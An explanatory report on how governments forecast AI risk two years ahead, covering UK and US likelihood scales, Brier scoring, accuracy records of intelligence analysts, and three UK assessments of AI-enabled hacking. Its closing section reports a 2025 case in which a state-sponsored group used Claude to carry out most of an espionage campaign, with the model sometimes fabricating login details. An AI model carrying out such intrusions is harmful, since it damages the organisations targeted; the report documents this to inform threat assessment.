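# Forecasting AI risk two years ahead for government decisions

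## What a two-year likelihood forecast says and how it is scored

Short-range forecasting of AI risk means estimating the probability that AI will make some harm possible, or more frequent, within about two years. Governments want these estimates because they have to decide now what to buy, what to regulate and which systems to defend first. Intelligence analysts use everyday phrases with fixed numerical ranges, such as "unlikely" for 25–35%. Expert panels and forecasting tournaments give percentages, and other researchers extend measured trends in AI capabilities. How much a planner should trust any of these forecasts depends on the forecasters' track record, which can be compiled only if their statements are specific enough to check.

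### One judgement, taken apart

In May 2025 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, published *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, a forecast of what AI would do for hackers over about two years. One of its key judgements is that if defences lag or do not change, there is a "realistic possibility" that critical systems, roughly the computers behind power, water, transport and hospitals, will become more vulnerable to advanced attackers by 2027.

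The forecast event is that critical systems become more vulnerable, presumably compared with May 2025. NCSC did not say how vulnerability would be measured. It could have chosen the number of successful intrusions, the share of systems without current security fixes, or the time an expert team needs to break in. Without a stated measure, two honest people could look at the same infrastructure in 2027 and disagree about whether the event had happened.

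The date "by 2027" is ambiguous. Strictly, it means by the end of December 2026, about 20 months after publication, but it could also mean by the end of 2027, nearly 32 months after. Later work has the same problem. The headline of NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026), a press release from November 2026, puts AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure "within two years", while Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Chief Warns of AI Ransomware Threat to UK Critical Infrastructure* gives the underlying judgement's date as "by 2028". The two periods match only if "by 2028" means late 2028.

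The likelihood is "realistic possibility", which in the UK's official table stands for 40% to just under 50%.

The assumption about lagging defences makes the judgement a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if a named event or policy occurs first. If operators patch and replace their systems quickly and nothing gets worse, NCSC will not have been wrong, because the condition failed and the forecast lapsed. A planner also cannot read 45% as the overall chance. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 70% chance of defences lagging, and a 10% chance of systems becoming more vulnerable even if defences keep up. The overall probability is then 0.70 × 0.45 + 0.30 × 0.10 = 0.345, or about 35%, for which the correct term is "unlikely".

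### The UK yardstick and the US bands

Defence Intelligence, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, developed a common scale of likelihood phrases in the early 2000s, according to a UK government news story. Analysts across the UK intelligence community now use an updated version, the probability yardstick, which ties each phrase to a range of probabilities called a likelihood band. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), whose office sets standards for UK analysts, presents the current version in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025). The American counterpart, Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), gives two parallel sets of phrases for one set of bands.

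| UK phrase | UK band | US phrases in the corresponding row | US band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0 to 5% | almost no chance; remote | 1–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% | very unlikely; highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% | unlikely; improbable | 20–45% |
| Realistic possibility | 40 to under 50% | roughly even chance; roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% | likely; probable | 55–80% |
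| Highly likely | 80–90% | very likely; highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95 to under 100% | almost certain; nearly certain | 95–99% |

The UK scale has no phrase for 5–10%, 20–25%, 35–40%, 50–55%, 75–80% or 90–95%, which together make up 30 of its 100 points. PHIA marks most of the limits as approximate, but an analyst whose best estimate is 52% still has to move it up or down to fit a band. The scale also excludes exactly 0%, 50% and 100%. An earlier UK government document, *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)*, prints the same scale with three bands in round numbers (0–5%, 40–50% and 95–100%) and the other four unchanged.

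The US bands cover 1% to 99% without gaps, but adjacent bands share an endpoint, so 20% is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". An American analyst who thought an event 42% probable would call it "unlikely", while a British analyst would call it a "realistic possibility". "Unlikely" covers 25 percentage points on the US scale and 10 on the UK scale, so anyone comparing the two countries' assessments of the same threat has to use the numerical ranges.

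The US government has not changed these bands since January 2015. The later amendments to the directive cover analysts' training and the ombudsman's office. FAS's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an independent list hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, still dates Directive 203 to 2 January 2015 and shows no replacement. However, all such policies are under review, according to a notice on an archived official list, ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*. ExecutiveGov's *DIA Issues 'Will to Fight' Analytic Guidance* reports that new guidance from the US Defense Intelligence Agency still directs its analysts to the standard.

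Analysts may not think in these bands. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former US analyst claims to have written and edited thousands of assessments, only a tiny percentage of which used the official framework; colleagues just wrote "likely" and "unlikely". The analyst proposes replacing the seven bands with four broad ones. Part of the complaint is mistaken, because the directive does not ask for precision to five points (its "likely" is 25 points wide). The testimony about usage is more troubling, because if a writer chose "likely" without consulting the table, the numbers the table assigns to that word were never the writer's estimate.

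Likelihood phrases can also change when others report them. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes NCSC's chief executive as saying it is "highly likely" that attackers will use AI against known weaknesses in old technology in critical infrastructure by 2028. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, from the London defence think tank RUSI, summarises the same speech but says "likely". Similarly, Infosecurity Magazine gives the November 2026 judgement on AI-powered malware in ransomware attacks as "highly likely", while *NCSC Annual Review*, a summary by the technology trade body techUK, gives it as "likely". Dropping "highly" lowers the forecast from 80–90% to 55–75%. Readers may then misread the phrase itself, as research on intelligence language shows they often do.

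### Likelihood is not confidence

A likelihood describes how probable an event is, while analytical confidence describes how sound that estimate is. PHIA has analysts rate their confidence High, Moderate or Low based on the quality of the evidence, how well they analysed it, and how quickly the subject is changing. Analysts also state where the remaining uncertainty comes from and how they could reduce it.

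Two forecasts can give the same likelihood with different levels of confidence. A fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and confidence in that figure is high because no further information will change it. An analyst might also estimate a 50% chance that a foreign government will test an AI-driven cyber weapon next year, but if that estimate rests on one informant's report, confidence in it is very low. A second informant's report could move it to 20% or 80% within days.

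Readers easily confuse confidence levels with degrees of likelihood. ODNI forbids analysts to put both in the same sentence, but NIU, the US National Intelligence University, describes senior officials who were confused by that combination. NIU adds that fifteen years of revised guidance had failed to define confidence levels unambiguously or to show that they give accurate insight into uncertainty.

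The weak point in AI forecasts is usually how fast AI changes. NCSC gave likelihoods in its 2025 assessment but published no confidence ratings for them, though it did warn that "technical surprise is likely". On NCSC's scale, "likely" means a 55–75% chance, in this case of something its analysts did not foresee. The warning is a reason for planners to review the other judgements well before their date arrives.

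### Why governments ask about two years

A two-year forecast roughly matches the cycle of public spending decisions. The UK Treasury has committed to a spending review every two years, so a forecast that reaches the next review can inform the current one. Threat planning follows a similar schedule. NCSC published AI threat assessments in January 2024 and May 2025, and a further report on AI-enabled threats in November 2026, at intervals of 16 and 18 months. Departments can therefore revise exercises, staffing and guidance before the older forecast expires.

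A two-year forecast is less suited to procurement. Around the time of the November 2026 judgements, Infosecurity Magazine reports, the government announced £60 million for the first phase of a national automated defence programme called Cyber Shield, and £70 million for a centre to track exposed and vulnerable systems. Cyber Shield is a five-year programme, according to techUK. A forecast to 2028 can justify its first contracts and help officials prioritise its early work, but it doesn't cover the conditions the finished system will face. The same problem arises whenever lead time, the time between deciding on a measure and the measure taking effect, is longer than the forecast horizon, the period the forecast covers. Officials must then commit money for conditions whose likelihood no analyst has yet estimated.

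A horizon of two years or less helps planners, and it also reflects the limits of what forecasters know. The UK government said it limited the horizon of its October 2023 paper on generative AI to 2025 because progress was rapid and experts did not agree on how to measure or compare the performance of models.

### What makes a judgement checkable

PHIA's Common Analytical Standards (2025) require judgements to be falsifiable and to contain a hypothesis, a verbal probability and a timeframe. Published judgements often lack one of these elements. The "within two years" headline gives an event and a date but no likelihood. In its summary line, NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) describes AI as "unlikely" to change hostile actors' goals and "highly likely" to make those actors faster and more efficient, but gives no date. In 2023 the UK government wrote that synthetic media "could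 comprise a large proportion of online content" by 2026, without specifying a probability band for "could" or a threshold for "a large proportion". PHIA warns against words like "might" because they imply a judgement without making clear what it is.

A forecast can have all the required parts and still be impossible to score if it lacks a settling rule, a statement fixed in advance of what observation by what date makes the forecast true or false. Another judgement in the 2025 assessment is that fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks are "unlikely" to 2027. NCSC wrote of their "development", so it is unclear whether a laboratory demonstration counts or only a crime. Under a workable rule, the event might count as having occurred if, by 31 December 2027, NCSC or an allied agency publicly confirms an intrusion into a defended organisation's network in which an AI system carried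 out every step from finding the way in to removing data, and no person chose or corrected a step. The rule would also have to cover the case where no such intrusion is confirmed. Attackers hide their methods, and if undetected cases count as "did not happen", the scoring favours whoever said "unlikely".

Some judgements can be checked but are nearly worthless as tests because they could hardly have turned out false. One example is the judgement that AI will "almost certainly" continue to make elements of hacking more efficient. A forecaster could build an excellent record by making only judgements like this one.

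### Calibration, discrimination and the Brier score

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance will happen. Discrimination is how well the forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not. Forecasters can have either without the other. For example, someone who knows that half of the events in a set will happen, and gives each one a 50% chance, has perfect calibration but no discrimination.

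The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, combines both in one number. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability given in each, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who is certain and right every time scores 0, one who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

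Analysts publish probability bands, so the scorer has to choose a number within each, usually the midpoint. For "likely" (55–75%), that is 65%. Each "likely" event that happens scores (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225, and each that doesn't happen scores 0.65² = 0.4225. If seven out of ten such events happen, the total is 0.8575 + 1.2675 = 2.125, and the Brier score is the average, 0.2125.

The score of 0.2125 is only slightly better than the 0.25 earned by forecasting 50% every time, although seven in ten is about as close to 65% as ten events allow. This does not mean the analysts made a mistake. "Likely" expresses a good deal of uncertainty, which worsens the score even when the forecasts are well calibrated. If all ten events had happened, the score would have improved to 0.1225, but the calibration would have been worse, because the analysts should have written "almost certain". The choice of midpoint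 has a fairly small effect. With seven events out of ten, scoring "likely" at 55% gives 0.2325, and scoring it at 75% gives 0.2125, the same as at 65%.

An eleventh judgement of "unlikely", with a midpoint of 30%, adds a penalty of 0.09 if the event does not happen and 0.49 if it does. A forecast of 50% would add 0.25 either way. The average penalty over all eleven judgements is 0.201 if the event does not happen and 0.238 if it does, so a single miss removes most of the forecaster's lead over someone who always says 50%.

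One miss cannot show that the analyst who wrote "unlikely" was badly calibrated. If ten independent events each have a 30% chance, the probability that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or 97%, so it would be more suspicious if none did. Six or more occurrences would suggest poor calibration, since a well-calibrated analyst would see that many only about 5% of the time. The ten "likely" judgements are just as noisy: an analyst whose 65% is exactly right will see between five and eight of the events occur about 82% of the time, and four or fewer about 9% of the time.

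How much a reviewer can learn from a single miss also depends on the phrase used. A "remote chance" has a midpoint of 2.5%, so the forecast receives a penalty of 0.95 if the event happens. That miss could be a one-in-forty accident or a sign of faulty reasoning, and a sensible reviewer would look hard for errors in the reasoning.

A forecaster can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. For example, three forecasters each assess the same twenty events, ten of which happen. The first gives every event a 50% chance. The second gives a 65% chance to ten events, of which seven happen, and a 30% chance to the other ten, of which three happen. The third uses the same two figures, but all of the 65% events happen and none of the 30% events do.

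| Forecasts | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% throughout | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| 65% and 30%; 7 and 3 happen | 0.001 | 0.040 | 0.211 |
| 65% and 30%; 10 and 0 happen | 0.106 | 0.250 | 0.106 |

The middle columns come from a standard decomposition of the Brier score, which equals calibration error minus discrimination plus a term for how unpredictable the events were to begin with (0.25 here, since half of them happened). Calibration error is the average squared gap between each stated probability and the frequency that followed it. Discrimination is the average squared gap between those frequencies and the overall rate. The third forecaster is much too timid but still has by far the best score, because every event given 65% happened and none given 30% did, so a planner who defended only against the events at 65% would have made no mistakes.

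These probability calculations assume that the events are independent, but the events in two-year AI forecasts mostly are not. If models improve faster than analysts expect, several events judged unlikely may happen together for that reason. Ten such misses are closer to one large error about the pace of progress than to ten separate errors. Likewise, ten correct forecasts in a slow period are closer to one correct judgement about pace than to ten separate successes.

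The Brier score applies only to forecasts, but government papers on AI also contain scenarios and backward mapping, which resemble forecasts. A scenario describes one way events could unfold so that planners can test their arrangements against it. Its author need not think it probable, so nobody is wrong if it doesn't happen. Backward mapping starts from a stated future condition, such as hospitals that can withstand AI-assisted attack in 2030, and works back to the decisions needed to reach it. Planners can use a forecast to estimate how soon the threat may arrive, but choosing the goal is a policy decision that no forecasting record can settle.

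## How government analysts' likelihood judgements have held up

Too few government forecasts about AI have reached their target dates to show whether the analysts who write them are well calibrated. The best records come from geopolitics, where researchers have scored thousands of judgements about wars, elections and alliances.

### Kent and the "serious possibility"

In March 1951 US intelligence agencies concluded in a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint assessment for senior policymakers, that a Soviet bloc invasion of Yugoslavia that year should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who had worked on the estimate, recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked him a few days later what odds the phrase meant. Kent answered about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which jolted the official because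 he and his colleagues had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other members of the board that had agreed the wording, and their figures ranged from about 20% to 80%.

No attack came in 1951. Under the Brier formula, the board member who had put the chance of attack at 20% would get a penalty of 0.04, Kent (at 65%) 0.4225, and the member at 80% 0.64. All of them had approved the same sentence despite these different estimates, so the sentence itself cannot be scored.

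Kent and a fellow board member, Max Foster, then tried to assign odds to phrases. They first gave a number to each of eleven phrases, but abandoned this because the evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions and readers would not have noticed them. Their second chart started from the odds and had five levels: "almost certain" (93%, give or take 6 points), "probable" (75%, give or take 12), "chances about even" (50%, give or take 10), "probably not" (30%, give or take 10) and "almost certainly not" (7%, give or take 5). They reserved "possible" for important events to which nobody could attach odds, and their first rule was that writers must never modify the word. "Serious possibility" broke that rule, as does "realistic possibility" in today's UK yardstick. PHIA defines the latter numerically, but this helps only readers who know the definition.

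Kent never got the agencies to adopt his chart, and the CIA later wrote in a headnote to his essay that his efforts to quantify judgements "did not prevail". But the tables that PHIA and ODNI now publish follow much the same design.

### The Canadian record

Canada's Intelligence Assessment Secretariat writes strategic assessments for senior officials. In internal versions of reports, analysts in its Middle East and Africa division gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, choosing from nine values between 0/10 and 10/10. "Very unlikely" might be 1/10 and "almost certain" 9/10. The finished reports omitted these numbers. *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) used the internal versions to score 15 analysts' forecasts from March 2005 to December 2011.

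Mandel and Barnes started with 3,881 judgements. A quarter of these explained past or current events and 15% were conditional forecasts, which left 2,315 unconditional forecasts. Analysts had given numerical probabilities for 1,943 of them. The rest used words like "could" and "might", which the division considered too vague to convert to numbers. Two experts from outside the division then judged whether the forecast events had happened. Each coded a separate set of forecasts, plus 50 that both coded as a check, and they agreed on 90% of those 50. They could give a definite yes or no for 1,562 forecasts. Most of the others were too loosely worded. Mandel and Barnes then dropped 48 that came from teams or lacked data, leaving 1,514.

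The accuracy figures therefore cover only the clearest 65% or so of the division's unconditional forecasts. NCSC's judgement about critical systems would have been excluded both because it is conditional and because it has no stated measure.

The analysts did very well on the forecasts that could be scored. Their average Brier score was 0.074, whereas forecasting the events' overall frequency every time would have scored 0.240. In the decomposition from the previous section, the analysts' score is 0.240 for the unpredictability of the events, minus 0.182 for discrimination, plus 0.016 for calibration error. They put 94% of events on the correct side of 50%. In a random pair of one event that happened and one that did not, they would have given the event that happened a higher probability about 94% of the time.

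Senior analysts were somewhat better than junior ones at giving higher probabilities to events that happened than to events that didn't. Forecasts of events within the next six months were no better than forecasts of events six months to about a year away.

Most of the calibration error was underconfidence. Events that analysts considered likely happened more often than the stated probabilities implied, and events they considered unlikely happened less often. The average gap was 7.6 percentage points. It was wider for difficult questions (a median of 10.6 points, against 4.4 for easier ones) and for questions that mattered more to policymakers (7.1 against 4.4). The result for difficult questions is surprising, because people are usually overconfident on them. Mandel and Barnes suspect the cause is a professional norm of caution among analysts who must defend their work to managers and sceptical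 readers. However, the analysts made few forecasts between 40% and 60%, so they were not simply avoiding firm judgements.

### Correcting the underconfidence afterwards

A consistent bias can be corrected after the forecast. Mandel and Barnes applied a formula that pushes probabilities away from 50%:

t = fᵃ / (fᵃ + (1 − f)ᵃ)

Here f is the original forecast, t is the corrected one, and a controls how strongly the correction pushes forecasts towards 0% or 100%, with a = 1 leaving them unchanged. The calibration error was smallest at a = 2.2, which turns 60% into 71%, 75% into 92% and 25% into 8%. The typical gap between the forecasts and how often the events happened fell from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. Rounding the corrected forecasts to the nearest point on the division's own scale made the gap 4.6 points.

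The formula keeps the forecasts in the same order, so discrimination does not change. It lowers the Brier score from 0.074 to about 0.060. This improvement of about a fifth is useful, but small compared with what the analysts had already achieved by telling likely events from unlikely ones.

The gain is probably overstated too, because Mandel and Barnes chose the value of *a* using the same forecasts they used to measure it. They advise other agencies to study their own records before adopting the correction. On the division's scale, the correction also turns 9 out of 10 into 10 out of 10, which presents analysts as certain when they did not claim to be.

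### Were the questions too easy?

Analysts may score highly only because they predicted the obvious. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, tested this on 3,622 forecasts. In 2,013 of them, they could convert phrases such as "likely" into numbers. Calibration and discrimination were again very good, and the analysts were again underconfident.

Two findings are fairly good evidence against the objection that easy topics explain the results. Key judgements, which carry the most authority in a report, were as accurate as the rest, but should have been less accurate if the objection were right. Forecasts at 5% or below, or 95% or above, discriminated less well than more moderate ones, even though analysts presumably save those figures for easy questions. A more serious weakness is that Mandel and Barnes could not code the other 1,609 forecasts,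 44% of the total. The full set did much better than guesswork even when these were all treated as 50% forecasts, but the uncoded forecasts gave officials little usable information.

### Why other officials did worse

*The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) found nearly the opposite. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO allies and partners at four defence colleges. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements and estimated the chance that each one was true. Most concerned current facts, such as whether NATO members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and some concerned future events.

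Statements that the officials rated 90% likely to be true were true 57% of the time, and those they rated 10% likely were true 32% of the time. Their average Brier score was 0.280, so a typical official would have done better by answering 50% to everything. They were even more overconfident on questions about the future. Some participants answered in phrases instead of numbers, and the statements they called "almost certain" were true only 68% of the time.

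Friedman also gave opposite versions of each question to different halves of the group. One half might estimate the chances that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS, and the other half the chances that ISIS had killed more. The two averages should add up to 100%, but across 280 questions they added up to 110%. People apparently find it easier to imagine how a claim could be true than how it could be false. An agency that asks analysts only how likely AI is to enable some attack may get inflated answers for the same reason. It could check by asking some of them how likely it is that AI will not enable the attack.

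Friedman's results probably differ from the Canadian ones because of how people produced the estimates. Friedman's participants gave quick answers to questions someone else had written, and he presents the results as a measure of intuition. The Canadian analysts worked on regions they knew, chose what to forecast, consulted other experts and had managers review their drafts. None of these studies shows how much each step helped. Still, a planner has better grounds for trusting a reviewed assessment than an estimate an official gives in a meeting, even if the same person produced both.

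Feedback also seems to help. Friedman had some participants spend about two minutes reading about how overconfident earlier groups had been. Their average Brier score was 0.274, against 0.291 for the rest (lower is better). That is a good improvement for two minutes of reading, but answering 50% to every question would have scored better, at 0.25.

Records of finished American assessments are smaller and more mixed. Friedman cites Nicholas Miller's analysis of 199 judgements on nuclear proliferation in National Intelligence Estimates, which found that the judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time. He also cites a study by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner of 99 forecasts by US analysts, which found that the forecasts were poorly calibrated overall. Readers in that study had to infer probabilities from the wording of the reports. Mandel objected, in *Too soon to tell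 if the US intelligence community prediction market is more accurate than intelligence reports* (2019), that the inferred figures were strongly correlated with the readers' own opinions. If he is right, the readers account for part of the poor score, and no one can tell how much because the reports did not give numbers.

### What rounding into bands costs

When the official table turns 62% and 74% into the same word, information is lost even if the analyst is well calibrated. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) measured this loss with data from the Good Judgment Project, a team in a series of forecasting tournaments funded by a US intelligence research agency. The data included 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 questions about world politics between 2011 and 2015.

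The researchers replaced each participant's percentage forecasts with the midpoints of the bands they fell into, then calculated how much this worsened the Brier score. They tried two bands (which convey roughly as much information as "we assess that"), three (low, medium and high), seven of equal width, and the seven uneven bands of the US directive. They compared results question by question, because forecasts on the same question are not independent.

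| Forecasters | Mean Brier score with original numbers | Loss: seven US directive bands | Loss: seven equal bands | Loss: three bands | Loss: two bands |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.153 | 0.7% | 1.9% | 11.8% | 31.4% |
| Untrained, working alone | 0.189 | 0.5% | 0.5% | 5.9% | 15.0% |
| Trained, working in groups | 0.136 | 0.8% | 3.3% | 17.8% | 48.6% |
| Superforecasters | 0.093 | 6.1% | 40.4% | 236.1% | 562.0% |

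For most forecasters, using the US directive's bands reduced accuracy by almost nothing. A 0.7% loss would worsen a group's score on a question from 0.153 to about 0.154. Using only two or three bands reduced accuracy much more, which is a good reason not to use "we assess" or a confidence level in place of a likelihood.

The enormous losses for superforecasters, here the top 2% of participants each year, are relative to penalties that were tiny to begin with. These people often gave probabilities close to 0% or 100% and were usually right. If one gives an event a 2% chance and it does not happen, the penalty is 0.0004. Replacing the 2% with about 7%, the midpoint of the lowest of seven equal bands, raises the penalty to 0.0049, which is about twelve times as large but still small. The US directive's lowest band is much narrower, and its midpoint of 3% gives a penalty of only 0.0009. Friedman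 and colleagues did not test the UK yardstick, but it has similarly narrow bands at both ends and should preserve most of the same information.

They also estimated how many equal bands of probability people could use before finer distinctions stopped making a detectable difference. The average was about six per question for the whole group and about eleven for an individual superforecaster. An hour of training in probability and working in a team both predicted who could make finer distinctions, but education and numeracy hardly did.

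### Readers who do not use the table

Readers often do not take "likely" to mean the exact midpoint in the official table, although the rounding test assumes they do. Wark's survey *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, published alongside Kent's essay, found general agreement on "probable" and some of its equivalents but much disagreement on other terms. Friedman and colleagues describe a damaging misunderstanding in 1961. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but told President Kennedy that the Bay of Pigs plan had "a fair chance of success". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were favourable.

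Misreading a likelihood phrase can add far more to a reader's error than rounding a probability. If an event has probability p and the reader believes r, the reader's expected Brier score is p(1 − p) + (p − r)². Suppose Kent's 65% for the Yugoslav attack was correct. A reader who understood him would have an expected score of 0.2275. Rounding 65% to 67.5%, the midpoint of the American "likely", would add 0.0006. Reading "serious possibility" as 30% would add 0.1225, roughly 200 times as much.

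Mandel and Irwin (2021) report similar results in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts*, a review of about ten years of Canadian research. Forecasts were accurate whether or not analysts had attached numbers, but accuracy fell substantially if readers interpreted the likelihood phrases for themselves. Mandel and Irwin recommend that agencies put numerical probabilities in their forecasts.

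Readers may misinterpret likelihood phrases even when a table at the front of a report defines them. In experiments with sentences from reports by the UN's climate panel, the psychologist David Budescu and colleagues found that readers tended to interpret the phrases as closer to 50% than the panel's definitions. Printing the numerical range next to the phrase in each sentence brought readers closer to the intended meaning.

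### The case for words

Defenders of verbal phrases argue that numbers suggest a precision that analysts do not have. Mark Lowenthal, whose textbook on intelligence Friedman and colleagues quote, asks what separates a 6-in-10 chance from a 7-in-10 chance "beyond greater conviction". In the tournament, finer numbers did carry more information on average, but for ordinary forecasters there was very little to gain beyond seven bands. Lowenthal's objection is stronger at the extremes. When the researchers rounded ordinary forecasters' most extreme estimates into the outermost of seven equal bands, the median score improved slightly, so some of those people were claiming more certainty than they had. A range such as 55–75% avoids false precision without leaving the reader to guess how likely the analyst thinks the event is.

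For some questions, analysts may not be able to justify even a range of probabilities. Kent complained that policymakers would not accept "impossible to estimate" as an answer and pressed analysts for figures anyway. He intended "possible", with no modifier, for these cases, so that analysts could signal a need for contingency plans without pretending to know the odds.

Analysts can put numbers on their forecasts without being slowed down too much. The Canadian division did so for 84% of its unconditional forecasts during more than six years of ordinary work. The tournament participants could choose any percentage but mostly used multiples of five or ten. An analyst who has to pick a band must already have a rough number in mind.

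Words also help a committee agree, but that agreement can be worth little. Members of Kent's board signed one sentence while holding views up to 60 percentage points apart. A word with a defined range is a better compromise. On the UK scale, a drafter who thinks the probability is 57% and another who thinks it is 72% can both honestly sign "likely", and the reader learns the range that contains both estimates. This works only if both drafters check the definition, and printing "55–75%" in the sentence makes it much harder to overlook.

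Kent called colleagues who preferred ordinary language "poets". He conceded to them that many readers are poets too, and will miss a writer's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses the term. This is a strong argument against relying on defined words alone, but not against printing the numbers.

### Applying these records to AI

The findings about misreading should also apply to AI, because they depend on the readers rather than the subject. The accuracy records are harder to apply to AI.

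The Canadian forecasts covered a year at most, and the average tournament forecast was made 76 days before its question closed. Neither record includes the 24-month forecasts that governments want for AI.

Political forecasters can also use base rates, meaning how often similar events have happened before. Most governments survive the year, and most hostile neighbours do not go to war in any given six months. In one forecast, Canadian analysts judged it "very unlikely" that either of two countries would start an offensive war in the next six months. An analyst can get many such judgements right by knowing the region and expecting it to change slowly.

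The base rate of an AI risk may change during the forecast period. Suppose a type of cyber attack has a 10% chance of happening each year. If that rate holds, the chance of at least one in two years is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9, or 19%, which the UK yardstick calls "highly unlikely". If better AI tools raise the chance to 20% in the second year, the two-year figure is 28%, or "unlikely". If they raise it to 50%, the figure is 55%, or "likely". The analyst knows the same about past attacks in all three cases, so the right phrase depends on how fast the tools improve. The geopolitical records don't measure how well analysts can judge that.

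Politics can also change suddenly. The Canadian study period ends with 2011, the year of uprisings across the Arab world, which the division covered. But Mandel and Barnes pooled all the years, so their overall score does not show how well the analysts did when the old base rates no longer held. For AI forecasting, the most useful comparison in the dataset would be between 2011 and the earlier years.

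Until someone compiles a comparable record for AI, planners should not assume that government analysts are underconfident about it. The Canadian correction would lower the midpoint of an "unlikely" judgement from 30% to about 13%. If the event happened, the planner's squared-error penalty would be 0.75 instead of 0.49. The correction would improve the planner's score on average only if events that analysts call "unlikely" happen less than about 22% of the time.

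## Three UK assessments of AI threats, checked against events

Three UK documents could start a record of this kind for AI. The government published a broad assessment of generative AI in October 2023, and NCSC published assessments of AI and hacking in January 2024 and May 2025. They use the probability yardstick and assess how far AI would automate cyber attacks. By December 2026, the main dates in the two older documents had passed, and the newest was at least a few weeks from its end date.

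### October 2023: generative AI to 2025

The UK government released the first assessment, known as Annex B, shortly before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Annex B covers the effects of generative AI (systems that create text, images, audio or video) on crime, terrorism, politics and infrastructure, but not its military uses. It draws on research, intelligence assessments and expert opinion, and describes a slowdown in the pace of development as "unlikely" (25–35%).

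They also judged generative AI "unlikely" to fully automate computer hacking by 2025, and open-source models, which anyone can download and run, "highly unlikely" (10–20%) to be more capable than the leading commercial models by then. They wrote only that criminals would be "less likely" to succeed in creating novel malware with generative AI. That phrase is not on the yardstick, and they did not say what it was less likely than.

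The October 2023 paper describes its forecast period as "to 2025" in most places and as "the next 18 months" in one, which would end in April 2025. "To 2025" could mean the end of December 2024, 14 months after publication, or the end of 2025, 26 months after. Whether the most important 2025 case of automated hacking counts depends on which end date is used.

### January 2024: the next two years

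NCSC published *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* on 24 January 2024. It assessed how AI would change the effectiveness of cyber operations over the following two years, and did not cover attacks on AI systems. It assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI" during that period.

NCSC's leading judgement was that AI would "almost certainly" (95 to under 100%) increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks. Lindy Cameron, then its chief executive, called the use of AI in attacks "evolutionary not revolutionary". NCSC thought it "highly likely" (80–90%) that only attackers with good training data, expertise and money would make sophisticated use of AI. It also judged that "more advanced uses" were "unlikely" before 2025.

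That last date was only 11 months away, although the document covered the next two years. A reader who remembered the two-year period and the word "unlikely" could easily have thought the reassurance lasted until January 2026.

NCSC also graded how much AI would help three groups of attackers at each stage of an attack. For example, novices would get "significant uplift" in tricking people into giving up passwords, but "no uplift" in lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others inside a network). More capable attackers would get only "minimal uplift" in lateral movement. These are some of the most specific forecasts in the three documents, since they name an attacker and an activity. However, NCSC did not define the grades, so readers cannot tell how much more help "moderate" means than "minimal".

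### May 2025: the period to 2027

NCSC published the successor on 7 May 2025. It covers only cyber intrusion, not other threats such as online influence campaigns. It drops the assumption about transformative AI, and its only explicit condition, about lagging defences, applies to the judgement on critical systems. NCSC judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely" to 2027, but thought it "highly likely" that AI-enabled tools would give a wider range of attackers the means to break into systems. It saw only a "remote chance" (above 0 to 5%) of universal access to AI for cyber defence by 2027, and concluded that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between organisations that kept pace with the threat and a large number that did not.

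NCSC's press notice, *UK critical systems at increased risk from 'digital divide'*, adds another possible end date. It describes the divide as emerging "over the next two years", a period that would end in May 2027, between the two readings of "by 2027" already discussed. NCSC also made one of its claims stronger in the notice. It wrote in the assessment that "there is a risk" of AI developers putting release dates ahead of security, without giving a probability, but wrote in the notice that developers "will almost certainly" do so, which means a probability of at least 95%.

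### What real attackers did in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude AI models, detected a group using its coding tool to break into other organisations. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about thirty targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic was highly confident that the Chinese state had sponsored the group.

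People chose the targets and built the system that directed the AI. Claude then did 80–90% of the work, and people stepped in for perhaps four to six critical decisions in each hacking campaign. Claude sometimes invented login details or presented public information as secret. Anthropic considered these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

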